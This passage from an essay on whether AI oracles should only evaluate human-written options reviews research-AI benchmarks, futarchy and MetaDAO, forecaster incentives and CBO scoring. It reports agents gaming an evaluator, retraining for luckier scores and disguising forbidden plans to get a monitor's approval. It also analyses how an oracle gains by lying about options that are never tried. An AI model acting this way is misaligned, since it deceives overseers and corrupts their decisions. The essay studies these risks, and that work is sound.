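People had thirty ideas for seven failures, or about four per failure. In the bell-curve model of menus, the best of four options averages 1.03 standard deviations above the typical one, and the best of 150 averages 2.65. The agents' best idea would therefore be far ahead even if people and agents had ideas of the same quality on average. Among the city's road plans, the same gap would mean saving 9.3 lives a year instead of 6.1. The model treats attempts as independent, but the agents' were not. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them used the same published technique, which reduces the advantage of making 150 attempts.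 Each agent could also see what had already worked and build on it, which increases that advantage.

An evaluate-only oracle could give people much of this advantage. It would forecast a score for each of the 30 ideas, and the researchers would drop the weak ones, revise the rest and ask again. The oracle couldn't invent a training method under the rule, but it could still forecast that a researcher's method will damage the model's ability to follow instructions. For these ten failures an oracle would add little, since researchers can test an idea with half an hour of training. Forecasts would be far more useful for the failures that Chen and colleagues expect to appear only when an AI works for days at a time, because each test of a remedy would be slow and expensive.

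*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) let people and AIs test their ideas on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or AI attempting a problem only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each person or AI had 40 hours on one chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

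They then compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts.

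So the best machine kept a fairly modest lead when people could test as well. The problems differ too much from the ten alignment failures for anyone to subtract one result from the other. Still, people with a good evaluator may not catch up completely, and the models are improving quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which ignore how quickly a model reached them, have doubled only about every 15 months.

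### What human ideas added to the machine search

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make a good starting point. They ran 30 searches that each began from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents that started from a human idea had to implement it faithfully and give it a fair trial before abandoning it. Both kinds of search did about equally well.

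Giving a team several ideas didn't help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams whose five agents each had a different one. The teams with five ideas tried more varied methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. Final scores differed little, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

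Every agent had read the survey of published methods, so even the teams without a human idea were drawing on years of human ideas. When the researchers removed the survey from a search on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although they tried this only once. A cautious reading of the comparison between teams is that one more idea, written in a day, adds little to what people have already published. That may be true of road safety, where a machine could read the reports of hundreds of cities, but it is less likely to be true of a field with almost no literature.

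People contributed more by choosing the tests. In one search, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document a model is reading. The researchers scored them on a single test, and their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap. On a second test of the same failure it closed only 2 per cent, and on a third it made the model 12 per cent worse. The agents had found a method that scored well with the evaluator but did almost nothing about the problem, much as a machine proposer might put painted road markings in every plan.

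Some agents knowingly exploited the evaluator, and 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of these attempts won, and only one reached the top three on its board. People can also retrain a model in the hope of a luckier score, but they get bored of it sooner.

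An independent check suggests that the last part of the search brought little improvement. For two of the failures, the researchers took methods from different places in the ranking and had another AI invent new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, with the worst behaviour scored from 1 to 10.

| | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
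| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are better, so the winning method on deception did no better than a middling one. Chen and colleagues don't settle on an explanation because they checked only four methods for each failure. The winners may have ranked first partly because of luck and quirks of the tests, or there may have been little room left to improve. Either way, a laboratory that stopped at a decent method would have lost almost nothing here. That is encouraging for short lists of options written by people, provided that the options are decent.

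Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the most successful ones. In the council's terms, people would write the list of outcomes and the machine would write the plans, which is nearly the reverse of the evaluate-only design. This works only when the tests are good, and the researchers warn that new or rare failures may have no tests for agents to test their methods against.

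### How well AI judges research proposals

The evaluate-only design has the machine judge proposals, and AI has so far been much less impressive at that than at running a search.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. An AI wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent, and the others ranged down to 41 per cent. Another experienced person would get an estimated 77 per cent.

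The human figure depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. The raters spent about six minutes on each proposal alone and another four discussing it, and the test keeps only the cases about which someone then felt sure. Before the discussion, the raters agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The models had no such discussion, so it is fair to conclude that they do worse than people who have talked a proposal over. How they compare with one person reading alone is much less clear.

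More capable models are not obviously better at this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents when Baig and colleagues published their results, but both scored near chance on TASTE. The test has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, and small differences between models mean little. But if general ability were enough, models this strong should have scored clearly above chance.

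Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, as all the plans on a council's menu do. It got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but the remedy is easy to apply. A council can ask how many people will die on its roads under a plan, without asking whether the plan is a good answer to the problem of road deaths.

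Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 did almost as well, at 58 per cent, when it rated proposals one at a time, so a council could avoid the problem by asking about each plan separately.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger test, *SoundnessBench*. They removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They then asked 12 models whether each plan was sound, meaning that the experiments could test the hypothesis. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers as sound and 458 as weak.

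| | Sound proposals that the models passed | Weak proposals that the models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Instructions to reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With ordinary instructions, the models approved nearly everything. Of all the proposals in the set, 58 per cent were sound, compared with 63 per cent of those a typical model approved, so approval was very weak evidence that a proposal was sound. With strict instructions, the models rejected most proposals, both sound and unsound. The gap between the pass rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 points with ordinary instructions and 16 with strict ones, so strictness did not make the models better at telling them apart. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve judges under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under strict ones.

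Some of the errors are excusable because the models saw only the plan, while the conference reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results. But Ho and colleagues also asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models had, and the models still passed 65 per cent of those the researchers called unsound. The 12 models date from the first part of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

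A general tendency to overrate plans would do less harm in an evaluate-only oracle than in a machine that approves or rejects plans. If the oracle overrates every plan by the same amount, the best plan still ranks first, so the council would choose correctly even though the results would disappoint it. But the council can't correct for an oracle that gives good and bad plans nearly the same score.

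Specialised training can make models a good deal better at judging research ideas. Researchers have trained small models on the publication record of eight social sciences to predict which of four journal tiers a research idea belonged to. In management, the best of these models was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a majority vote of experts and an average of 31 per cent for leading general-purpose models. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The trained models were also more confident when they were right, which is useful in a forecaster. So the poor scores on other tests may partly reflect a lack of suitable training. But these models have learned to predict which ideas journals accept, while a council would want to know which plan will save lives.

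### Agreeing with experts and predicting results

All of these tests measure agreement with researchers, reviewers or journal editors. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE to find out which worked. If the experts are wrong about a proposal, a model that correctly predicts its success loses a point, as AlphaGo would have for move 37.

The city instead needs its oracle's forecast to match the later count of deaths. There is little evidence about whether models can do this. Jaffe and Sherburn knew of no earlier test that separated research judgment from coding, asked for the judgment before anyone knew the outcome, and scored it against what happened. Their own test does all three, but it lets the model design a series of experiments and learn from each result. The model needs some idea of what will work to avoid wasting its 40 hours, but even a mediocre forecaster can do well by learning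 from quick feedback. An oracle forecasting deaths in 2028 would get no feedback until that year.

The strongest evidence of AI skill in research therefore comes from systems that propose experiments and learn from them, which the evaluate-only rule forbids. When AI only judges options written by humans, it either does poorly or has hardly been checked against real outcomes.

The automated researchers' records could be used for a better test. An agent wrote a description of each of their 1,601 methods before training began, and most later received a measured score. Someone could show a model two of these descriptions for the same failure and ask which method would close more of the gap. A high success rate would mean that forecasts can replace at least some experiments, and human researchers could use them to improve a menu before training anything. A rate near 50 per cent would mean that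 the agents owed their success to the testing and that an oracle without tests would have little to offer. The test would still involve only small models and half-hour experiments, which are very different from a road network.

### Machine ideas that people did not have

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the view, suggested by Move 37, that a list of options written by people may leave out the machine's most valuable ideas. They gave six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026.

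On a measure of shared ideas, the machine proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18 per cent as much as the papers overlapped with one another. The models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approach. For example, one human team retrained part of a network so that it would need to fetch less data from storage. A model addressing the same problem proposed software to predict what the network would need next, without changing the network itself. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals hardly closed the gap. These models had no test results to work from, so this finding fits the view that the agents in the alignment study gained a lot from theirs.

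A proposal that no human paper shares could be a missed opportunity or a bad idea. Eleven reviewers read 192 documents without knowing which came from people, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 75 | 71 |
| AI proposals that match a human paper | 66 | 54 |
| AI proposals that match no human paper | 61 | 47 |

The reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that only machines came up with. If they were right, a council that bars proposals from models like these would lose mostly weak plans.

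These ratings call for caution. The reviewers were predicting success, which is hard even for experts. Those watching Lee Sedol play AlphaGo could not tell whether move 37 was a blunder. The reviewers also correctly suspected that 86 per cent of the AI proposals came from a machine, which may have led them to rate those proposals lower. The human papers had an unfair advantage because the researchers had already carried out the work, and ideas that failed badly would seldom have become papers. Most of the six models were small or cheap, and well short of the strongest available. But reviewers can also overrate AI ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experts initially preferred ideas from AI, but the advantage shrank once people had carried the ideas out.

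A low average also matters less when someone has to choose only one option, because a thousand strange plans with a poor average may include a few excellent ones. The reviewers did rate some of the unmatched proposals highly. Finding the excellent plans requires a good evaluator, which Go players have and most researchers do not. With a judge that passes three-quarters of weak proposals, adding a thousand strange plans to the options would probably do more harm than good. With a better judge, the machine's odd ideas would be worth having, and banning them would be a greater loss.

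The oracle might not need to be banned from every part of proposing options. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If this holds more widely, people would lose little by choosing the problem and the broad approach themselves, but would lose more by also working out every detail. The evaluate-only rule requires them to work out every detail, because otherwise the oracle would have to fill in what was missing.

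## Decision markets: forecasts for options that are never tried

In a decision market, people submit proposals, and traders bet on how an agreed measure will turn out with and without each one. The organisation then adopts whichever option has the best forecast. This is close to the evaluate-only design, with a crowd of traders in place of the oracle. As with the council's procedure, nobody learns how a rejected option would have turned out. Because the traders have money at stake, economists have worked out how this missing information can tempt a forecaster to lie.

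The economist Robin Hanson proposed running whole governments this way and called the system futarchy. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a system in which voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

Hanson's post *Futarchy Details* gives a simpler example, in which a company uses two markets in its shares to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. Trades in the first market count only if she leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the second count only if she stays. If the price is $52 in the first market and $50 in the second, traders think the company is worth more without her. The company then dismisses her, and the organisers cancel every trade in the second market.

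Hanson wants market prices to determine the decision, not just inform it, because traders who don't know when a decision will be made have to guess what news will arrive before it. Under his scheme, people have no further say once they have agreed on the measure and written the proposals, but a council with an evaluate-only oracle can still reject every plan in the table.

### How MetaDAO decides

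Hanson spent decades looking for organisations willing to try this. The main one so far is MetaDAO, a "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group that holds money in common and makes decisions through software on a blockchain. Since November 2023, MetaDAO and other organisations using its system have put at least 96 proposals to traders. CoinDesk (2025) reported that MetaDAO's co-founder moved to hire Hanson as an adviser, so he is not a neutral observer.

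Anyone may submit a proposal or trade. Each proposal opens a pass market and a fail market in the organisation's own token, and trading runs for several days. Under the rule described in Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, a proposal passes if the token's average price over the period is at least 3 per cent higher in the pass market than in the fail market (an earlier version required 5 per cent). Software then carries out the proposal. Because the price is an average, a burst of buying in the last few minutes has little effect. According to a company filing published by Blockworks, any three of six human keyholders can also remove or cancel proposals.

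In October 2025, traders rejected one proposal to raise money by selling tokens and approved another. The rejected plan, described in The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, was to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at about $4.08 each, roughly 30 to 40 per cent below the market price. The approved plan was to sell up to 2 million tokens privately and disclose every sale within 24 hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says this raised $10 million, so buyers paid at least $5 a token on average. The two prices are hard to compare because the token had risen more than fivefold around then, but the terms probably decided the results. Traders could judge whether a proposed sale was acceptable, but somebody still had to draft an acceptable one.

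*DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports that at another point, too few proposals were getting through for MetaDAO to act efficiently. MetaDAO temporarily appointed two "benevolent dictators" to act on its behalf. The case study warns that requiring a vote on every action slows urgent responses and limits creativity. A city that put all its decisions through an evaluate-only oracle could have the same problems, however good the forecasts were.

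Bankless reports that traders also once overruled MetaDAO's own team by approving the destruction of some of the organisation's tokens. This is some evidence that open proposals and independent forecasts can lead to decisions that insiders would not have made. It is much harder to tell whether those decisions were good, because nobody knows what would have happened to the token otherwise. MetaDAO is also an easy case, because its members share one aim, a higher token price, and can check the price at any time. The council's members don't all want the same thing, and they would have to wait until the end of 2028 for their death count.

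### Who should write the proposals

Hanson worries more about having too many proposals than too few. If they arrive too quickly, traders can't study them all and bad ones may pass. He would auction a fixed number of proposal slots, perhaps one a day or week. Anyone whose proposal passed would receive perhaps a third of the value that traders expected it to add. He would start with a smaller share, so that the organisation didn't overpay for easy and obvious ideas. In *Merkle’s Futarchy*, where he discusses a rival design, he also prefers to start with a high bar for adopting new laws, because he fears what might pass under a low one.

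Paying students for ideas did not help them list solutions to their university's parking shortage. The students had to come up with ideas on the spot. An auction might work better because it is open to everybody, so it can attract someone who already has a good idea.

The weakness of Hanson's payment is that it depends on the forecast rather than the result. Suppose traders expect a proposal to add $3 million, so its author gets $1 million. If half of that forecast is luck, as in the earlier model of the optimizer's curse, the proposal adds $1.5 million and the organisation keeps only $500,000. Experienced traders may correct for the curse, since they lose money if they don't. But the payment still rewards authors for finding proposals that traders overrate.

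A proposal can also be correctly forecast to score well and still be bad for the people it affects. Hanson imagines an organisation that measures its success by the total capital invested in it, so far $100. Someone offers to invest one more dollar in exchange for 60 per cent of the ownership. If nothing else changes, the measure rises to $101, so traders should approve the deal, even though the existing owners would lose most of what they own. He calls this the hardest problem he knows of in futarchy. He tentatively suggests letting approved proposals restrict later ones, so that owners can ban such deals early on.

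Authors can also gain from how they present a proposal. A reader of Hanson's post points out that news before the decision affects the pass market unevenly. Suppose a token is worth $100 and a proposal is equally likely to raise it to $110 or lower it to $90. If traders expect to learn which before the vote closes, they will pay close to $110 in the pass market, because bad news would make the proposal fail and cancel their trades. An author could therefore promise an important announcement and never make it. The proposal would pass at a price close to $110, even though its expected effect on the token's value is zero.

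*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists several ways to make a proposal trade at a high price without creating matching value. It concludes that a robust system needs people to review proposals first, so such a system can't be both fully open and fully automatic. The evaluate-only design already has these reviewers if the council looks at the plans as well as the numbers.

The forecast for doing nothing also needs careful wording. If traders expect a rejected proposal to pass next month anyway, the pass and fail prices will be nearly equal, and even an excellent proposal may miss the 3 per cent margin. Hanson's remedy is to vote first on a promise not to reconsider the proposal for a long time. A council would likewise have to tell its oracle that a rejected plan would not be reconsidered for a long time, because "if the city rejects the speed plan" could mean rejecting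 it for a month or for good.

### False forecasts that nobody checks

Someone who wants a particular result can try to buy it. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes how Ben Hawkins proposed buying $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price, then spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through. Much of that went into the pass market, to make it look as if the deal would raise the token's value. The proposal failed because other traders bet against him, a check that a lone oracle doesn't have.

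Hudson's lone forecaster misreports only to improve its score, and a small example shows how much it can gain. Suppose option A has a 0.6 chance of success and option B has a 0.1 chance. The decision maker adopts the option with the highest forecast, then scores the forecaster on the result by the quadratic rule. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For option A, a forecast of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.16 if the option succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, or 0.24 on average.

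| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option adopted | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.24 |
| Dishonest forecaster | 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.09 |

By understating A, the forecaster cuts its expected penalty by more than half, and the decision maker's chance of success drops from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The same rule would reward honesty if there were only one option. It fails here because nobody tries A, so the forecaster incurs no penalty for the false forecast.

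The forecaster can't do this by overstating B. It would have to rate B above 0.6, and the decision maker would then try B, making the expected penalty at least 0.34. The lies that reduce its expected penalty are always about options that people reject, so they are very hard to catch. Over many decisions, the tried options that it had rated at 10 per cent would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, and an auditor who compared its forecasts with the results would find an excellent record.

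Under this rule, an honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when success or failure is certain. So the forecaster is better off if people adopt an option with a 2 per cent chance of success than if they adopt one with a 95 per cent chance.

The council's oracle has a similar incentive to mislead. Its expected penalty, the sum of the squared errors for the three bands of deaths, is 0.555 for the speed plan, 0.665 for the junction plan and 0.545 for the patrol plan. The oracle would therefore do best if the council chose the patrol plan, which is the least likely to keep deaths below 30. It gains very little by steering a cautious council away from the speed plan, but much more by steering a bold one away from the junction plan. The oracle would also have to predict how the councillors will choose, whereas in a decision market everyone knows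 that the option with the highest forecast will be chosen.

### Whether competition fixes it

Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that a single expert can have this incentive. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that it can also arise in a market, where each trader earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast.

In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports her beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting that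 forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment. Unlike the forecaster who prefers predictable options, she steers the company towards the option she knows more about than the market does.

Hanson finds it "hard to take this problem seriously" when many traders compete. The example partly supports him. If another trader could reply, that trader would restore wind to 2/5, the company would choose wind, and the trader would expect to earn 0.32 points. The woman who lied would lose the same amount. She gains from lying only if she trades last or nobody else knows enough to correct her.

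Real markets may not have enough informed traders for this. Pine Analytics puts trading on futarchy proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025, less than Hawkins alone had spent on his attempt, though it rose to $3.6 million in the next quarter. Hanson would subsidize trading with about a third of the value that proposals add. A council with one oracle has no competition, and a second copy of the same system might favor the patrol plan for the same reasons.

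### Choosing at random

A false forecast is risky for the forecaster if people might try the option anyway. Rating A at 0.05 when its true chance is 0.6 brings an average penalty of 0.54 if people adopt A. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of adoption. They pick the option partly at random, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of picking that option.

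Suppose the decision maker adopts the option with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time.

| | Expected penalty without the division | Expected penalty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Dishonest forecaster | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone is not enough here, because the dishonest forecaster still does better. Dividing the penalty by the option's chance of being chosen removes that advantage. An option with one chance in ten then counts ten times as much when it is chosen, so the forecaster's average penalty is the same as if people had tried and scored both options. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know he won't mark, but they will prepare evenly if he might mark any of them and gives more weight to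 the ones he rarely picks.

The drawback is that people must sometimes carry out an option they believe is bad. In this example, that lowers the chance of success from 60 per cent to 55. Adopting the worse option only 1 per cent of the time would raise it to 59.5 per cent, but each score for that option would then have to be multiplied by 100. If the forecasters are human, somebody has to fund payments of that size. An AI might go through hundreds of decisions before it received one of these scores.

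The decision maker must also be willing to carry out whichever option the draw picks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to adopt a bad option may not be credible. If the draw picks the patrol plan after the oracle has forecast more deaths under it, the councillors will be tempted to draw again, and an oracle that expects them to do so can safely lie. In some cases, refusing to adopt the option would be right. For example, the need to keep its forecaster honest doesn't justify a defence ministry giving a first strike even a one-in-a-million chance.

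Random choice is much more reasonable when people can try an option on a small scale. The council could rebuild one junction chosen by lot, much as Armstrong's research funder pays for a randomly chosen comparison project. It would learn something about the junction plan without committing the whole city to it, but it would learn little about the effect of rebuilding twelve.

Hanson suggests approving proposals at random about 1 per cent of the time for a different reason. Market prices may reflect what adopting a proposal reveals as well as what it causes, and *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* treats this flaw as fatal. Hanson accepts that the random decisions would have a real downside.

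The method removes only the incentive that the scoring itself creates. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses the same weighting to choose among public projects, and notes that a manipulator can still wait until the final stage to change the forecasts. A trader like Hawkins, who stands to gain from the decision itself, may accept a bad score. An oracle that wanted a particular plan for its own reasons might do the same.

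### Paying for results instead of forecasts

The decision maker can avoid choosing at random by asking one expert to name the best option and paying the expert a share of the proceeds. If a share pays 1 when the chosen option succeeds, its expected value is 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B, so the expert recommends A.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what such payments can achieve when the decision maker always follows the expert's recommendation. They prove that any rule that reliably rewards honest advice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Selling the shares at rising prices also reveals the expert's forecast. If the first share costs 0.01, the second 0.02 and so on, an expert who recommends A will buy until the price reaches their forecast of 0.60.

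That price is the only fact about A's results that the payment can get the expert to report honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the decision maker can't also reward the expert for honestly reporting how widely the results might vary, or how likely a particular outcome is, because any such reward makes the expert prefer predictable options again. Suppose the best option leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad option always leads to the same outcome. Under a quadratic reward for accuracy, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.1 points for the best option and 1 point for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

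So the council could get an honest recommendation this way, but not its table of nine probabilities. The reward would fix the council's attitude to risk in advance, as with Armstrong's oracle that only names a plan.

Shares also give the expert a stake in the result, which is ordinary for a human consultant but much more worrying for a powerful AI. A system rewarded for a low death count gains as much when the police miss deaths as when fewer people die. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when several experts advise, none should be able to profit from the project going badly. Scientist AI was designed to have no stake in either the success or the failure of a project.

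The city could avoid both remedies by training its oracle only on fixed records from other cities, in line with Bengio and colleagues' proposal. But those records mostly cover plans that cities adopted. If cities tend to reject a certain kind of plan, the records will contain few results from it, and even an honest oracle's forecasts for such plans will be the least reliable in the table.

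## Budget offices that cost other people's proposals

Few organisations use decision markets, but public budget offices have been forecasting the effects of other people's proposals for decades. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting office, does the same for parties' election manifestos, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assesses the government's tax and spending plans. In all three countries, politicians write the options and choose between them, much as the council does with its road plans.

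The forecasters are quite unlike an AI oracle. They are economists, on the whole no cleverer than the people who write the proposals, so outsiders can follow their reasoning and catch their mistakes. They explain their answers over the phone, and some publish ideas of their own. They mostly forecast money, and they usually give a single figure, whereas the council's oracle gives a probability for every outcome. We can therefore learn little from their record about what a forecaster with dangerous aims would do, but we can learn more about how proposers behave once a forecast can decide whether their plans succeed.

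### What CBO estimates

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that lawmakers would no longer depend on the president's staff for budget figures. The office has about 270 employees. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. By its own choice, it makes no policy recommendations. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* counts that choice among the reasons for the office's influence.

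The estimates are only advisory, but they are very influential. The budget committees can use them to enforce spending limits but don't have to (CBO, 2024). Sarin (2025) reports in *Broken Budgeting* that members of Congress often refuse to vote on a bill until they have seen its estimate, known in Washington as its "score".

CBO takes each bill as written, regardless of what its authors meant or how they might later change it, but it does predict how people will react. To estimate the cost of a national preschool programme, for example, forecasters had to guess which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children. They estimated $109 billion over ten years. The bill left those decisions to states and parents, and CBO could forecast them without designing any part of the programme. The preschool forecast was easier than one for the €2 million for safer roads around schools,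 because preschools are familiar and the preschool money had a fairly definite use.

The final figure is meant to fall in the middle of the range of likely results. A council given only that figure could not have seen that its junction plan was risky.

### Redrafting a bill to improve its score

CBO published about 1,100 cost estimates in 2024, according to its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, and answered thousands of requests for technical help. Many of these requests arrive while committee staff are still drafting. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025), an analyst may reply with a figure or a range, or may only say whether the bill would raise spending. Sometimes the analyst also explains the "key levers" that determine the cost, which shows the drafter what to change.

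The National Taxpayers Union's *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* (2024) reports that lawmakers frequently ask for informal estimates in order to get a favourable score. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Bressman and Gluck, 2014) surveyed 137 people who draft legislation for Congress. The survey was mainly about the rules that courts use to interpret laws, but the drafters kept bringing up other influences, including the score, which had "an enormous impact on statutory language". One said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". Drafters routinely changed a bill's text to bring it within a budget target.

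The survey doesn't show how many rounds a typical bill goes through or how much each round changes. Outsiders can't easily find out, because CBO may keep its help with draft legislation confidential, though published versions of a bill give a partial view. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, named the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, as the best example of a bill that lawmakers wrote with the score in mind.

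President Obama had promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit. In July 2009 CBO estimated that the first House bill would add $239 billion over ten years. By the end of October the House had a version that would reduce deficits by $104 billion. CBO estimated that the package that became law the following March, based mainly on a Senate bill, would reduce them by $143 billion.

Some of this improvement came from real savings and new taxes. But the first House bill had included a large increase in Medicare's payments to doctors, which the House moved into a separate bill costing roughly $200 billion. This improved the health bill's score by about that much, although the House still intended to spend the money. About $70 billion of the final reduction came from a new insurance scheme for long-term care, in which people would pay premiums for at least five years before they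 could claim. The scheme would therefore take in much more than it paid out during the ten years covered by the score. Its supporters had wanted it for years, so they didn't invent it to improve the score. The government abandoned the scheme as unworkable in 2011, and Congress later repealed it.

Redrafting turned a bill that would have increased the deficit into one that would probably reduce it, as the council would hope. It also produced changes that improved the forecast but not the budget. Nobody had to deceive CBO to get these changes. Even if its estimate of each text was sound, the drafters would still gain by moving costs out of the text or past the end of the period the estimate covered.

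A forecaster's assumptions can also become part of the plan. The Affordable Care Act was unclear about whether people could get tax credits in states where the federal government ran the insurance market, and CBO had assumed that they could. Gluck (2012), in *The "CBO Canon" and the Debate Over Tax Credits*, suggested that courts might consider the budget score when they interpret a law. There is a good argument for this, since Congress had the score when it voted. But the forecaster's assumption would then fill a gap that the drafters had left in the law.

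### A limit on the number of questions

CBO gives much shorter answers when many people request them at once. For the 2025 defence bill, it reviewed 3,563 proposed amendments: 752 in a House committee, 1,778 before the full House debate and 1,033 before the Senate debate. It assessed whether each would affect revenue or direct spending, which continues without an annual vote. The 1,778 amendments for the full House came from 353 members, or about five each. Most members were asking about a handful of separate ideas, so this was closer to evaluating a very long list of options than to evaluating repeated redrafts of one proposal.

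Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) describes a hearing at which a senator asked agency heads about using artificial intelligence. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, agreed that it could make the office more efficient and said that the office receives far more requests for estimates than it can handle.

The shortage frustrates lawmakers, but it also limits redrafting. A committee that waits days for each answer might try five versions of a bill, while one with an AI oracle could try five hundred in a morning. It would find more real savings, but also more changes like the one that moved the doctors' payments into another bill, and more of the forecaster's mistakes. A council with a fast oracle would have to limit the number of rounds itself, and its staff would probably resent the limit.

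### Forecasters who publish options

Every two years the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a volume of options for reducing the deficit, with an estimate for each one. The options come from many sources, and CBO doesn't say which it prefers. The evaluate-only rule would forbid an oracle AI from producing such a list, since a list affects which options people consider even if it doesn't recommend any of them.

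Some Dutch evidence suggests that political parties draw on such lists. The CPB publishes studies of "promising" policies in fields such as health and taxation, partly to help parties prepare their manifestos. Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink (2022), in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, the CPB's review of its own costings, found that more than a third of the roughly 550 measures in those studies reappeared in the plans that parties submitted for the 2021 election. The parties also confirmed that they had used the studies when choosing their measures.

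The parties didn't necessarily get those ideas from the CPB. Many of the measures must have been in circulation already, and parties also drew on lists from government ministries. But measures from a CPB study are attractive to a party that is about to face a CPB costing, because the party already has a good idea of what number it will get. Even a better measure would be riskier if nobody had costed it.

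Some of the people interviewed for the review wanted the CPB to offer coherent packages instead of separate measures, and more innovative options, such as designs for a wealth tax. Users of an evaluate-only oracle would very likely make the same request. It is fairly harmless in the CPB's case, because any party can find an economist able to judge a proposed wealth tax. The students who missed more than 20 good ideas for their university's parking problem would have done better with a list of options like this.

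### The British ban on alternatives

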